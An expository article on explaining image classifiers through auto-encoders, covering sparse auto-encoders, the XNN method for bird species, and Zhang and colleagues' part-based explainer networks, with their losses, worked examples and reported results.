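# Middle-level explanations of image classifiers using auto-encoders

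## Hidden layers, auto-encoders and mid-level concepts

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". The network computes several layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the label. These are called hidden layers because they appear in neither the input nor the output. Training adjusts the network until it labels a large set of examples correctly, but nobody decides what the intermediate numbers stand for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, they mean.

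A middle-level explanation describes a classifier's work in terms of mid-level concepts, which are recognisable features between the pixels and the label, such as a beak, a stripe pattern or a curve. One way to look for these concepts is to train a second network, an auto-encoder, which rewrites a hidden layer's numbers as a new list, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. But the auto-encoder has its own training goal, so an entry that neatly matches "beak" may reflect something the classifier computes, or it may depend heavily on the auto-encoder's setup.

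### Activation vectors

A classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and applies a simple rule to each sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A hidden layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector, and each entry in it is called a neuron.

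In a convolutional network, the layers slide small filters across the image, so a hidden layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one per image position. Each filter supplies one entry of the vector at each position, so a "neuron" in a convolutional layer usually means a whole filter, or channel. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, works with such grids from InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that researchers have examined neuron by neuron.

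*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches instead. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 entries in the "Base" size of the model and keeps that length through all twelve layers. The model processes one additional vector, the class token, alongside the patch vectors, and the output layer predicts the label from the token's final state. Researchers can train an auto-encoder on the patch vectors or on a single vector for the whole image. Each patch vector corresponds only loosely to a place in the picture, because every layer lets each patch draw on all the others.

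### What heat maps and single neurons leave open

A common way to explain a classifier's decision is a heat map, which marks the image regions that contributed to the class score. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woodpecker, the northern flicker. The heat map for that prediction highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. The viewer has to guess whether the colour or the shape of the eye and stripe mattered, and how much they counted compared with the feathers. Such maps highlight the head or upper body for almost any bird, so they do little to distinguish one species from another.

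*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) showed crowd workers heat maps from networks that could rely either on the pictured object or on a caption printed in the image. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. That was a demanding test, and a later review of user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), is less negative. It concludes that heat maps can help when the cause of an error is in a particular place, but are of little use when knowing the place does not reveal the cause.

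The obvious alternative is to interpret neurons one at a time, which sometimes works. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves of one orientation and a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show where this approach fails, using another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron isn't detecting a subtle quality that these things share, since images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, their single connection is effectively 25 connections.

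A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that involves many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five artificial properties with two numbers. When the properties were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour.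 The network can work despite this interference only because the properties rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on small networks with artificial data cannot establish what happens in a real classifier. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field mostly about language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and an auto-encoder can find readable units even where there is no superposition.

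Most work with auto-encoders also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network stores each concept as a direction in its activation space, so an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, such as concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces, and therefore call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

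### The auto-encoder

An auto-encoder learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a code. Here the input is an activation vector x from a classifier whose weights stay fixed, and the training needs no labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form, which with lighter notation is:

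z = s(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b, typically close to the average activation vector, from its input, multiplies the result by a table of weights W_enc, and applies a rule s that sets many of the entries to zero. This produces the code z. Each entry of z is a unit, which papers also call a latent, a feature or a concept. The decoder multiplies z by a second table, W_dec, and adds b back to get the rebuilt vector x̂. Each unit has its own column of W_dec, called its atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The dictionary size is the number of units.

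Training lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second part penalizes the use of many units, and λ sets its weight. The decoder can only add up atoms, which is the form the linear representation hypothesis predicts. An auto-encoder will therefore describe a layer as a sum of directions even if the classifier does not store its concepts that way.

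A narrow code has fewer units than x has entries. Ten units cannot carry everything in 768 numbers, so the code must compress x, keeping whatever helps the training goal most. It cannot give separate units to more properties than the layer has neurons. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) points out that principal component analysis, the classical way of summarising data by a few directions, has the same limit. A wide code can have more units than the layer has neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 units for vectors of 768 numbers. But a wide code with no other constraint could copy its input, rebuilding x perfectly without explaining anything. Sparse auto-encoders therefore add a sparsity requirement, which allows only a few of the many units to be active at once. The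 main versions differ in how they enforce it.

- L1 adds up the absolute values of the code and penalises the total, which also pushes the active units below their proper size.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries of each code and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so a complicated one can have more active units than a plain one.
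- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a threshold for each unit, zeroes the unit below it, and penalises the number of active units instead of their size.
- Matryoshka, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains nested auto-encoders of growing size together, so that the first few units must rebuild the vector on their own, then a larger group, and so on.

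In a small example, x = (4, 5, 2), b = (1, 1, 1), and the auto-encoder has four units with the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same four directions as its weights. Subtracting b from x leaves (3, 4, 1). Multiplying by the four directions gives 3, 4, 1 and, for the last, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A TopK rule with k = 1 keeps only the 5, so z = (0, 0, 0, 5). Decoding gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), and adding b gives (4, 5, 1). The single active unit accounts for the activity of the first two neurons, while the third value is off by one, a squared error of 1.

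With a plain ReLU in place of TopK all four units would stay on, the first two neurons would count twice, and the rebuilt vector would be (7, 9, 2), with a squared error of 25. A real encoder has to learn weights that avoid this. Several codes are open to it even in so small a case:

| Code z | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1, 0) | (4, 5, 2) | 0 | 8 |
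| (0, 0, 1, 5) | (4, 5, 2) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 0, 5) | (4, 5, 1) | 1 | 5 |

The top two codes rebuild x exactly. With an L1 penalty, (0, 0, 1, 5) has the lower loss of the two because its entries have a smaller sum. Once λ exceeds 1, (0, 0, 0, 5) has the lowest loss, even though it does not rebuild x exactly. The activation vector is the same in every row, so the choice of code depends on the auto-encoder's loss. Different auto-encoders can therefore give different units for the same layer.

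Rao and colleagues concede that sparsity does not guarantee units a person can interpret, though many of the units in their experiments were interpretable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) go further in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular atoms and few active units are at most necessary conditions for a match with human concepts.

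### Recognisable, present, used

Suppose an auto-encoder has a unit that seems to represent "striped belly". To check whether people can recognise this concept, researchers collect the images or patches on which the unit is most active and look for what they share. The strongest examples alone can mislead, so Gorton sampled images from ten levels of activation between zero and the unit's maximum.

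The concept "striped belly" is present in a classifier if the classifier's activation vectors carry that property. A unit that seems to detect the concept may instead respond to something that accompanies it. If most of the striped birds in a collection sit on reeds, a unit that responds to reeds will look like a stripe unit on those photographs. Klotz and colleagues therefore ask for pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, and check whether the unit's activation changes in the right direction. Scores that skip such a test are hard to interpret, partly because auto-encoders with random weights can do well on some of them.

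A hidden layer can contain information about a property that the classifier does not use for its decision. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a neuron most are not always those where it contributes most to the prediction. Evidence of use comes from intervening on a unit, which means changing its activation, passing the altered activation vector through the rest of the network and measuring the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing a unit removes the effect, whether activating only that unit produces it, and whether anything else changes.

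These answers can occur in any combination. A unit may determine the label even if no one can name what it represents, or have no effect on the label even if its meaning is clear.

### Classifiers, general encoders and bird photographs

The question of use also depends on the kind of network being studied. InceptionV1 learned to classify from labelled photographs, so its hidden layers serve a particular set of labels. Much recent work looks at general encoders, which turn an image into vectors without a fixed list of classes. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the encoder of the same name at Meta, using 142 million images without labels or captions.

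A general encoder becomes a classifier when someone adds an output layer and trains that layer on labelled images, often leaving the encoder unchanged. Until then, the encoder makes no class decisions for a unit to contribute to, even if the unit is present and recognisable. Once the output layer is added, whether the classifier uses a given unit may depend on the set of labels. Rao and colleagues put the output layer directly on the auto-encoder's units, which guarantees that the new classifier works through them. This classifier differs from the one that would result from putting the output layer on CLIP's own vectors.

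The CUB-200-2011 dataset (Caltech-UCSD Birds) recurs throughout this research. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with marked body parts and labels for 312 visual attributes such as bill shape or belly pattern. It is useful here because related species often differ only in such details, and because researchers can check an auto-encoder's units against attribute labels that were made without one. Chiaburu and colleagues use the 5,794 images in its standard test set, and Klotz and colleagues match units to its attributes. However, the attributes are features that people notice about birds, so a unit that matches none of them may still correspond to something the classifier relies on.

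## Reducing a layer to five features per bird species

In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) made one of the first attempts to explain an image classifier with an auto-encoder. They began the work at Oregon State University and later extended it into a journal paper with user studies. They wanted short explanations made of things a person can picture, such as "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings, and a beak". They also deliberately avoided attribute labels. A classifier for early-stage cancer, for example, may rely on patterns that doctors have not yet described, and a method limited to known attributes would miss them.

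Qi and colleagues called their system an explanation neural network, or XNN, and the auto-encoder inside it a Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder. An XNN attaches to one layer of a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights. For the CUB birds, the classifier was a convolutional network called VGG19, and the XNN was attached to its first fully connected layer. Every neuron in that layer draws on the whole image, so each photograph gives a single activation vector with 4,096 entries. The encoder reduces these to 800 numbers, then to 100, and finally to five units, which they call x-features. A weighted sum of the five units approximates the score that VGG19 gives to one species, before the final step that turns all the scores into probabilities.

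Qi and colleagues trained a separate XNN for each of the 200 species, using 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of other birds. They reasoned that people cannot take in many factors at once, and that a handful of units can imitate one score far more easily than 200 scores.

### The three terms of the loss

Let x be the activation vector, z the code, v the weights of the five units and y the classifier's score for the species. Training minimises

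loss = F + βR + ηP

- F, the faithfulness term, is the average of (v·z − y)² over the training images.
- R, the sparse reconstruction term, is the average of log(1 + qQ_k) over the neurons, where Q_k is the decoder's average squared error on neuron k.
- P, the pull-away term, is the average of cos²(z_l, z_m) over all pairs of different units, where z_l lists the activations of unit l on every training image.

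The settings β and η weigh the terms against each other, and q controls the shape of the reconstruction penalty.

With the faithfulness term alone, the encoder can reach a useless solution by making one unit equal to y, with a weight of 1, and ignoring the others. F is then zero, but the explanation is only "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". Qi and colleagues call this a degenerate solution. They saw something close to it when they trained a network with three units on faithfulness alone. Two of the units were nearly identical, and only one of the three was positive.

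The reconstruction term prevents the five units from just copying the score, because the decoder has to rebuild neurons from the same units. Thousands of neurons vary in different ways from image to image, and the score alone is not enough to recover them. However, much of that variation has nothing to do with the species in question, so if the decoder had to rebuild every neuron equally well, the five units would fill up with information about other birds and backgrounds.

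The logarithm lets the decoder rebuild some neurons poorly. Suppose q = 1 and two neurons each have an average squared error of 5. The penalty is 2 × log 6, or about 3.58. If the decoder instead rebuilds one neuron perfectly and has an error of 10 on the other, the penalty is log 1 + log 11, or about 2.40. An ordinary squared error would add up to 10 in both cases. Because the penalty grows slowly once an error is large, it is lower when the decoder rebuilds some neurons well and the rest poorly. Training determines which neurons are rebuilt well, and it favors those that the units can rebuild while still predicting the score.

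The pull-away term penalizes units that duplicate each other. Its value for a pair of units is 1 if their activations are proportional across the training images, and 0 if their lists of activations are at right angles, as when the two units are never active on the same image.

"Sparse" has a different meaning here than in the sparse auto-encoders of the previous section, as Qi and colleagues pointed out in an early version of the paper. In an XNN, sparsity concerns which neurons the decoder rebuilds rather than how many units are active, so all five units may be active on every image. The XNN's loss also includes the class score, which steers the units towards information that predicts one label, whereas the units of a typical sparse auto-encoder can describe anything in the layer. Because the XNN's encoder has intermediate layers, a unit need not correspond to a single direction in the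 classifier's activation space.

### Golden feathers and kitchen lamps

Qi and colleagues drew a heat map for each unit on each image to find out what the unit stands for. They used ExcitationBP, a method that traces a neuron's activation back to the pixels. They printed the unit's contribution to the imitated score (its activation times its weight) above each map.

For a photograph of a European goldfinch, the two main units contributed about 63.1 and 15.2. The first unit's heat map covered the yellow plumage and the second's covered the forehead, so Qi and colleagues interpreted them as "golden feather" and "red forehead". The feather unit contributed about four times as much as the forehead unit. For a green-tailed towhee, the split was more even, with about 37.2 for "green feather" and 28.5 for "red crown".

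The contributions are exact because the imitated score is a plain sum, but the names are much less certain. Like the flicker's heat map in the previous section, the goldfinch maps don't establish that the unit depends on the gold colour rather than the texture or outline of the feathers. Recolouring the bird would have tested this.

Qi and colleagues also trained XNNs on a second classifier, VGG16, for ten kinds of room from the Places365 collection of scene photographs. They were surprised by some of the units, including a kitchen unit whose heat maps always fell on lamps and a bedroom unit that responded to rectangles such as picture frames and windows. A list of kitchen objects drawn up in advance might have left out lamps, which is an argument for working without labels. But these findings depend on the heat maps being right, and the Oregon State group later wrote in a review of its own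 work, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), that ExcitationBP was not always reliable. Heat maps of this type tend to settle on conspicuous areas such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. Lamps and window frames are conspicuous in most rooms, so the heat maps may have marked them for that reason alone.

### Comparison with simpler methods

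Qi and colleagues compared the XNN with three networks trained on only part of its loss. The first used only the faithfulness term, the second added ordinary reconstruction of every neuron, and the third kept that reconstruction but dropped the faithfulness term. They also compared the XNN with Lasso, a standard statistical method that picks a few of the layer's own neurons and fits a weighted sum of them to the score, and with a single heat map drawn directly from the class score.

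They measured faithfulness as the average gap between the real score and the imitated one. They measured orthogonality using the correlations between the units' heat maps, with uncorrelated maps scoring 0. Locality describes how many body parts or objects a heat map covers. CUB marks each of 15 body parts with a single point, so they divided the image into regions around the nearest point, added up the heat in each region and computed the entropy of those totals. The table reports the exponential of this entropy, which is roughly the number of parts covered. Lower values are better in every column.

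| Method | Birds: score gap | Birds: overlap | Birds: parts | Rooms: score gap | Rooms: overlap | Rooms: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.17 | 0.66 | 7.2 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 15.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.13 | 0.98 | 11.4 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 16.0 |
| Faithfulness, full reconstruction | 0.20 | 0.88 | 9.0 | 1.55 | 0.46 | 16.1 |
| Full reconstruction only | 4.00 | 0.63 | 8.4 | 4.66 | 0.27 | 15.8 |
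| Lasso | 3.79 | 1.21 | 8.2 | 4.34 | 0.47 | 15.3 |
| Single heat map | – | – | 13.0 | – | – | 15.8 |

A gap of 0.17 is small, since the bird scores usually lie between 0 and 50. When Qi and colleagues replaced the real score with the imitated one, VGG19's label stayed the same on 99.99% of the bird test images. For rooms, the figure was 94.8%, only 6.4 percentage points above the 88.4% for the network without a faithfulness term.

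The Lasso result shows that the layer spreads information about a species across many neurons. On 30 of the species, a sum of about eight neurons missed the score by 3.70 on average, and even a sum of 232 neurons missed it by 1.03. Five units do much better because each can combine all 4,096 neurons.

On birds, the XNN's heat maps are clearly more focused than those of the faithfulness-only network, but they still cover about seven of 15 parts on average. That is a lot for a unit that is supposed to stand for a single feature, and reviewers of the paper objected to the number. The 2021 review replies that six of the 15 parts sit close together on the bird's head, so a slightly blurred heat map there will touch several at once. The layer itself may also set a limit. Qi and colleagues drew heat maps for VGG19's own neurons and got the same average of about 7.2 parts, so the XNN did not separate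 parts any better than single neurons did.

The locality scores barely differ between methods on the room photographs. The labels are too fine for this purpose. They divide things on a bed into about 15 categories, so a unit that covers the whole bed scores as if it mixed many concepts.

### Showing the units to people

Qi and colleagues asked 30 participants to sort photographs of four similar gull species from CUB into groups, a task that most people find hard, and measured how well the groups matched VGG19's predictions. The score was 56% without any explanation, 62% with a single heat map and 72% with heat maps from an XNN that used seven units to cover all four species. On microscope images of four types of breast cancer cell, the participants scored 75% without an explanation and 79% with the XNN, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

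The gull result suggests that the units carry information that helps people tell the species apart, but they could do so even if people disagreed about what each unit means. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people agree on the meanings, using 12 CUB species and a five-unit XNN for each. The XNNs had the same accuracy as the original classifier for 11 of the species and slightly higher accuracy for the green jay.

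For each image, the researchers kept only the "significant" units, the smallest set that supplies at least 90% of the positive part of the score. This left an average of 1.2 to 2.9 units per image, depending on the species, and 1,502 heat maps from 691 images in total. Five annotators then sorted the heat maps for each species into groups and named the groups in their own words. They did not see which unit a heat map came from and could leave out any map that made no sense to them.

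For most species, the annotators left out roughly 20% to 40% of the maps. Some of these highlighted the edge of the picture or an indistinct patch of background, and others were too unusual to form a group. Most images had at least one named map, but most annotators named all the significant maps for fewer than half of the images. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues explain that one unit usually dominates the score, while the weaker ones rarely produce a recognisable pattern. The annotators agreed on which maps were readable. The most common outcome was for all five to name a map, and the next most common was for none to name it.

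The named concepts matched the units only loosely. For each named group, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues calculated the share of maps that came from the group's most common unit. This share ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across species and averaged 0.71. For each unit, they also calculated the share of its maps that carried its most common name, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.77 and averaged 0.57. A typical unit therefore had several names, even when the same person did all the naming. The common tern had the lowest figure and the red-winged blackbird the highest.

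A unit that merges several features would be expected to produce this pattern. Qi and colleagues had found a clear case in the downy woodpecker, whose males have a red spot on the head that females lack. One unit's heat maps fell on the red spot in males and on the stripes of the head and body in females. The 2021 review explains the cause with an example of six images of one species, where feature A appears in three and feature B in the other three, and either is enough to recognise the bird. A single unit meaning "A or B" predicts the score perfectly and does not overlap with any other unit. The faithfulness and pull-away terms give no advantage to separate units for A and B, and with only five units available, merging them frees a unit for another feature. The review says such mergers were common in the group's experiments, and that a remedy would need a measure of whether a unit represents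 one thing to a human, which nobody knows how to compute automatically.

Annotators agreed with each other more than their names agreed with the units. On average, two annotators had both named 79% of the maps that either had named. Of these shared maps, 78% fell into corresponding groups when each group could have only one partner, and 91% did when one person's group could match several finer groups of the other's. The wording varied more, with equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose", in 57% of matched groups. Including pairs where one name covers part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", raises this to 98%, but that is a generous standard. *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (2021), a follow-up on two recognition tasks, also found significant agreement between participants. Later studies with people and language models test the meaning of units more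 directly.

Once the maps have names, they can be used to summarise the reasons for a whole species. In one annotator's summary of the black-capped vireo, "eye" was the only reason for 88% of the images. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues took this to mean that the network looked only at the eye area. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because some annotators named a map after its brightest spot and ignored fainter regions, and nobody covered the eye to see whether the classifier still recognised the bird.

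### Imitating a score and computing it

The XNN's five units depend only on VGG19's activation vector, and they closely predict the class score on photographs that were not used to train them, so the layer must contain the information they carry. This does not show that VGG19 itself uses those five quantities to reach its score, because the XNN replaces the classifier's remaining layers with its own and is trained only to reproduce the score.

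Many different sets of units can do that. Suppose the goldfinch units contribute a and b, and we replace them with two units equal to a + b and b, with weights 1 and 0. The imitated score does not change for any image, and no information is lost because a decoder can recover a by subtraction. But in the photograph above, one unit would now contribute 78.3 and the other nothing, so the explanation would no longer include "four times as important as the forehead". The pull-away term is mainly what separates the two versions, and its designers chose it for readability, not because VGG19 has any such property. The same problem appears in real networks. In the comparison table, the faithfulness-only network imitates the bird scores slightly better than the XNN does, but its units are spread over 11 parts instead of seven.

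The pull-away term may even discourage units from tracking features accurately. If most goldfinch photographs show both golden feathers and a red forehead, two units that accurately track these features will be active on the same images, and the term penalises this overlap.

The other fixed choices also affect the result. Qi and colleagues tested the number of units and found that extra ones received zero weight, which supports their view that recognising one species takes few features. But using so few units also makes mergers like the woodpecker's more likely. Training one XNN per species hides whatever the species have in common. The same 4,096 neurons process images of both the towhee and the goldfinch, but the towhee's "red crown" and the goldfinch's "red forehead" are units of two separate XNNs, so the method cannot show whether VGG19 uses one detector for red on the head or several.

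Intervening on the units could settle more of this, but the XNN is poorly suited to it because its decoder is designed to leave some neurons unreconstructed. Feeding the rebuilt vector to the classifier would therefore disturb its output even if no unit were changed.

Qi and colleagues altered the images instead. They kept only the pixels that the heat maps highlighted, filled in the rest with an image-repair algorithm and gave the result to VGG19. In the early version of the paper, VGG19 classified 84.3% of images correctly with the units' heat maps and 67.4% with a single heat map, compared with 88.0% for the original photographs. This gap could mean that the units capture more of what the classifier needs, but five heat maps can also reveal more of the picture than one. When Qi and colleagues kept the same number of pixels for both methods in the revised version, the gap almost vanished.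 With 1,000 pixels, accuracy was 83.0% with the units' heat maps and 82.6% with a single heat map.

The group's later experiments raise a further difficulty for any explanation that gives one list of contributions per image. The 2021 review reports a search through 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large general-purpose image collection, for small regions that alone keep at least 90% of a classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, even when the regions could share at most one of the image's 49 patches. If a classifier can recognise a bird by either its head or its wing, no single list of contributions fully explains the label. By then the group held that a visual explanation needs a causal relationship with the classification, and had moved on to methods that cover or reveal parts of the image.

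XNNs also gave good results only when attached to a fully connected layer near the output, where little computation remains to imitate. When Qi and colleagues attached them to VGG19's convolutional layers, the average gap on bird test images rose from 0.17 to 3.95 at the last pooling layer and 10.88 at the first. The gap on training images at that first pooling layer was only 2.63, which suggests that the XNN had overfitted. Qi and colleagues concluded that without faithfulness an XNN "is no longer an explanation of the original DNN".

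## Separating convolutional layers into object parts

Qi and colleagues could imitate VGG19's scores well only near the output. In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) worked on the convolutional layers below, where a neuron can respond to one place in the picture. They aimed to produce units that each represent one part of an object, such as a bird's head.

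Three of the five researchers, Zhang, Wu and Zhu, had retrained the classifier itself the year before. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) added a loss that encouraged each neuron to respond to a single object part. VGG16's accuracy at telling birds from other images fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, although its accuracy at sorting six kinds of animal rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. Retraining also does not explain a classifier that is already in use. The 2018 system therefore moves the same loss into a separate auto-encoder, the explainer network, and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

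### Two tracks and a decoder

The explainer takes its input from the layer just below the classifier's last convolutional layer. Its encoder has two tracks. The interpretable track consists of two convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU and a mask that deletes activity away from the strongest point. The ordinary track has one convolutional layer and no mask, and is there for textures and anything else that parts leave out. Zhang and colleagues divide each channel by its average activity, so that the tracks are on the same scale, and then add them:

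code = p × interpretable + (1 − p) × ordinary

Training adjusts the weight p, a single number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues call the filters of the second interpretable layer "interpretable filters", and these are the units they try to name.

The explainer's decoder rebuilds two later layers of the classifier, the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, rather than its own input as most auto-encoders do. This lets the code drop information that the classifier is about to discard. When training starts, the decoder is a copy of fc6 and fc7, and the first interpretable layer is a copy of the classifier's last convolutional layer. Together, the interpretable track and decoder are then close to a replica of the classifier's upper half, with masks and one layer of random weights inserted.

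Training minimises

loss = Σ λ_l ‖x̂_l − x_l‖² − η log p + Σ λ_f F_f

- The first sum is the reconstruction error on fc6 and fc7.
- The term −log p is 0 when p = 1 and grows as p shrinks, so it shifts activity into the interpretable track.
- F_f is the filter loss of unit f, which is low when the unit behaves like a part detector.

The filter loss also affects p. For the second interpretable layer, Zhang and colleagues compute this loss on the mixture of the two tracks and note that this encourages a large p. Only the reconstruction term then limits p.

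### The filter loss on a 3-by-3 map

For each image, a unit produces a grid of activations, one per position, called its map. The maps in the experiments were roughly 6 to 14 positions wide, but a 3-by-3 map is enough to show how the filter loss works. A map of this size has ten templates, one for the part at each of the nine positions and one for an image without the part.

The template for a part has the value τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1) at each position, where τ is a small constant, n is the width of the map and d is the number of horizontal plus vertical steps from the part. For a part in the centre of a 3-by-3 map, this gives τ at the centre, −τ/3 at the four positions beside it and −τ in the corners. The template for an absent part is −τ everywhere.

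To score a map against a template, one multiplies the two position by position and adds up the results:

| Map | Best score with a part template | Score with the absence template |
|---|---|---|
| 6 at the centre, 0 elsewhere | 6τ | −6τ |
| 3 in two opposite corners, 0 elsewhere | 0, a tie between two corners | −6τ |
| 0 everywhere | 0, a tie between all nine | 0 |

The first two maps contain the same total activity, but only the first clearly fits one template. The scores then become probabilities:

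p(x|T) = exp(score of x with T) / Z_T

Here Z_T is the sum of exp(score) over the unit's maps for all images, so a map's fit depends on how well the other maps fit the same template. The empty map therefore counts as a case of absence, since no map can score above 0 with the absence template, while many maps do with the other templates.

The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

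F = − Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log( p(x|T) / p(x) )

Mutual information measures how much knowing a map reduces uncertainty about which template applies. Each of the ten templates has a prior probability of 1/10, so mutual information would range from zero, if the maps gave no information about the template, to log 10, about 2.3, if every map identified one template with certainty. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering F reduces uncertainty about whether the image contains the unit's category of object and about where the part is on the map.

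Computing this exactly is slow, so they approximate it. They assign each unit to the category whose images activate it most. On images of that category, the target is the template at the map's current peak, and on all other images it is the absence template. In effect, training strengthens whatever peak a unit already has and suppresses the rest. This requires each image's category, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim that training needs no sample labels, unless the categories come from the classifier's own predictions.

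The mask imposes a similar pattern directly. It takes the template at the map's peak, sets the negative values to zero and multiplies the map by the result. On a 3-by-3 map, only the peak survives. On a 14-by-14 map, if the peak is away from the border, the mask keeps a diamond of 25 of the 196 positions and weakens the activity towards the diamond's edge. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the retraining work, reports how much of a neuron's activity fell inside this area before masking. In VGG16 networks for six animals, the share was 57% with the filter loss and 37% without it, so the mask deletes a good deal of activity even after training with the loss.

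The filter loss and the mask don't depend on what the peak falls on, so a unit that peaks on the beak in one photograph and on the tail in the next can have just as low a loss as one that always peaks on the beak. Zhang and colleagues assume that a pattern found in several places on an object is probably a texture, while a pattern found in one place is a part. This assumption has some support, because a unit applies the same weights at every position and so responds to similar patterns wherever they appear. But a unit can also respond to very different patterns, as the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts does.

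### Tests on six animals and on birds

Zhang and colleagues tested explainers on four convolutional classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG16. They used CUB and Pascal-Part, a collection of photographs with outlines of animals' body parts. In the first setting, each classifier distinguished one of six Pascal-Part animals from other images. In the second, the three VGG networks classified images of all six animals. In the third, each classifier distinguished CUB birds from other images, with all 200 species treated as one category.

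They judged the units by location instability. For each image, they found the point in the photograph corresponding to the peak of the unit's map, then divided its distance from a labelled landmark by the image's diagonal. The landmarks were the head, neck and torso in Pascal-Part and the head, back and tail in CUB. The unit's score for a landmark is the standard deviation of this distance over the 100 images that activate the unit most, and location instability is the average score over landmarks and units. A unit that always peaked at the same distance from the head would score 0 for that landmark. If the distance alternated between 10% and 30% of the diagonal, the score would be 0.10.

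To measure how much information the explainer lost, Zhang and colleagues fed its version of fc7 back into the classifier and counted the errors.

| Test | Classifier | Instability: classifier | Instability: explainer | p | Error: classifier | Error: explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal | AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.71 | 4.60% | 8.20% |
| One animal | VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.097 | 0.81 | 3.18% | 8.58% |
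| One animal | VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.90 | 2.26% | 10.97% |
| One animal | VGG16 | 0.139 | 0.090 | 0.87 | 1.34% | 6.12% |
| Six animals | VGG-M | 0.135 | 0.097 | 0.90 | 6.12% | 6.62% |
| Six animals | VGG-S | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.93 | 5.95% | 6.97% |
| Six animals | VGG16 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.86 | 2.03% | 2.17% |
| Birds | AlexNet | 0.150 | 0.091 | 0.58 | 4.41% | 10.98% |
| Birds | VGG-M | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.86 | 2.66% | 6.84% |
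| Birds | VGG-S | 0.148 | 0.070 | 0.95 | 2.76% | 8.53% |
| Birds | VGG16 | 0.137 | 0.049 | 0.96 | 1.09% | 6.04% |

The explainer's units are more stable than the classifier's neurons in every row of the table. The paper reports their instability as 35.7% to 68.8% of the classifier's, but this range leaves out the six-animal tests, where it is 72% to 85%. The main text reports that error rose by 0.14 to 1.02 percentage points, but this range covers only the six-animal tests. The appendix reports rises of 3.6 to 8.7 points in the other two settings.

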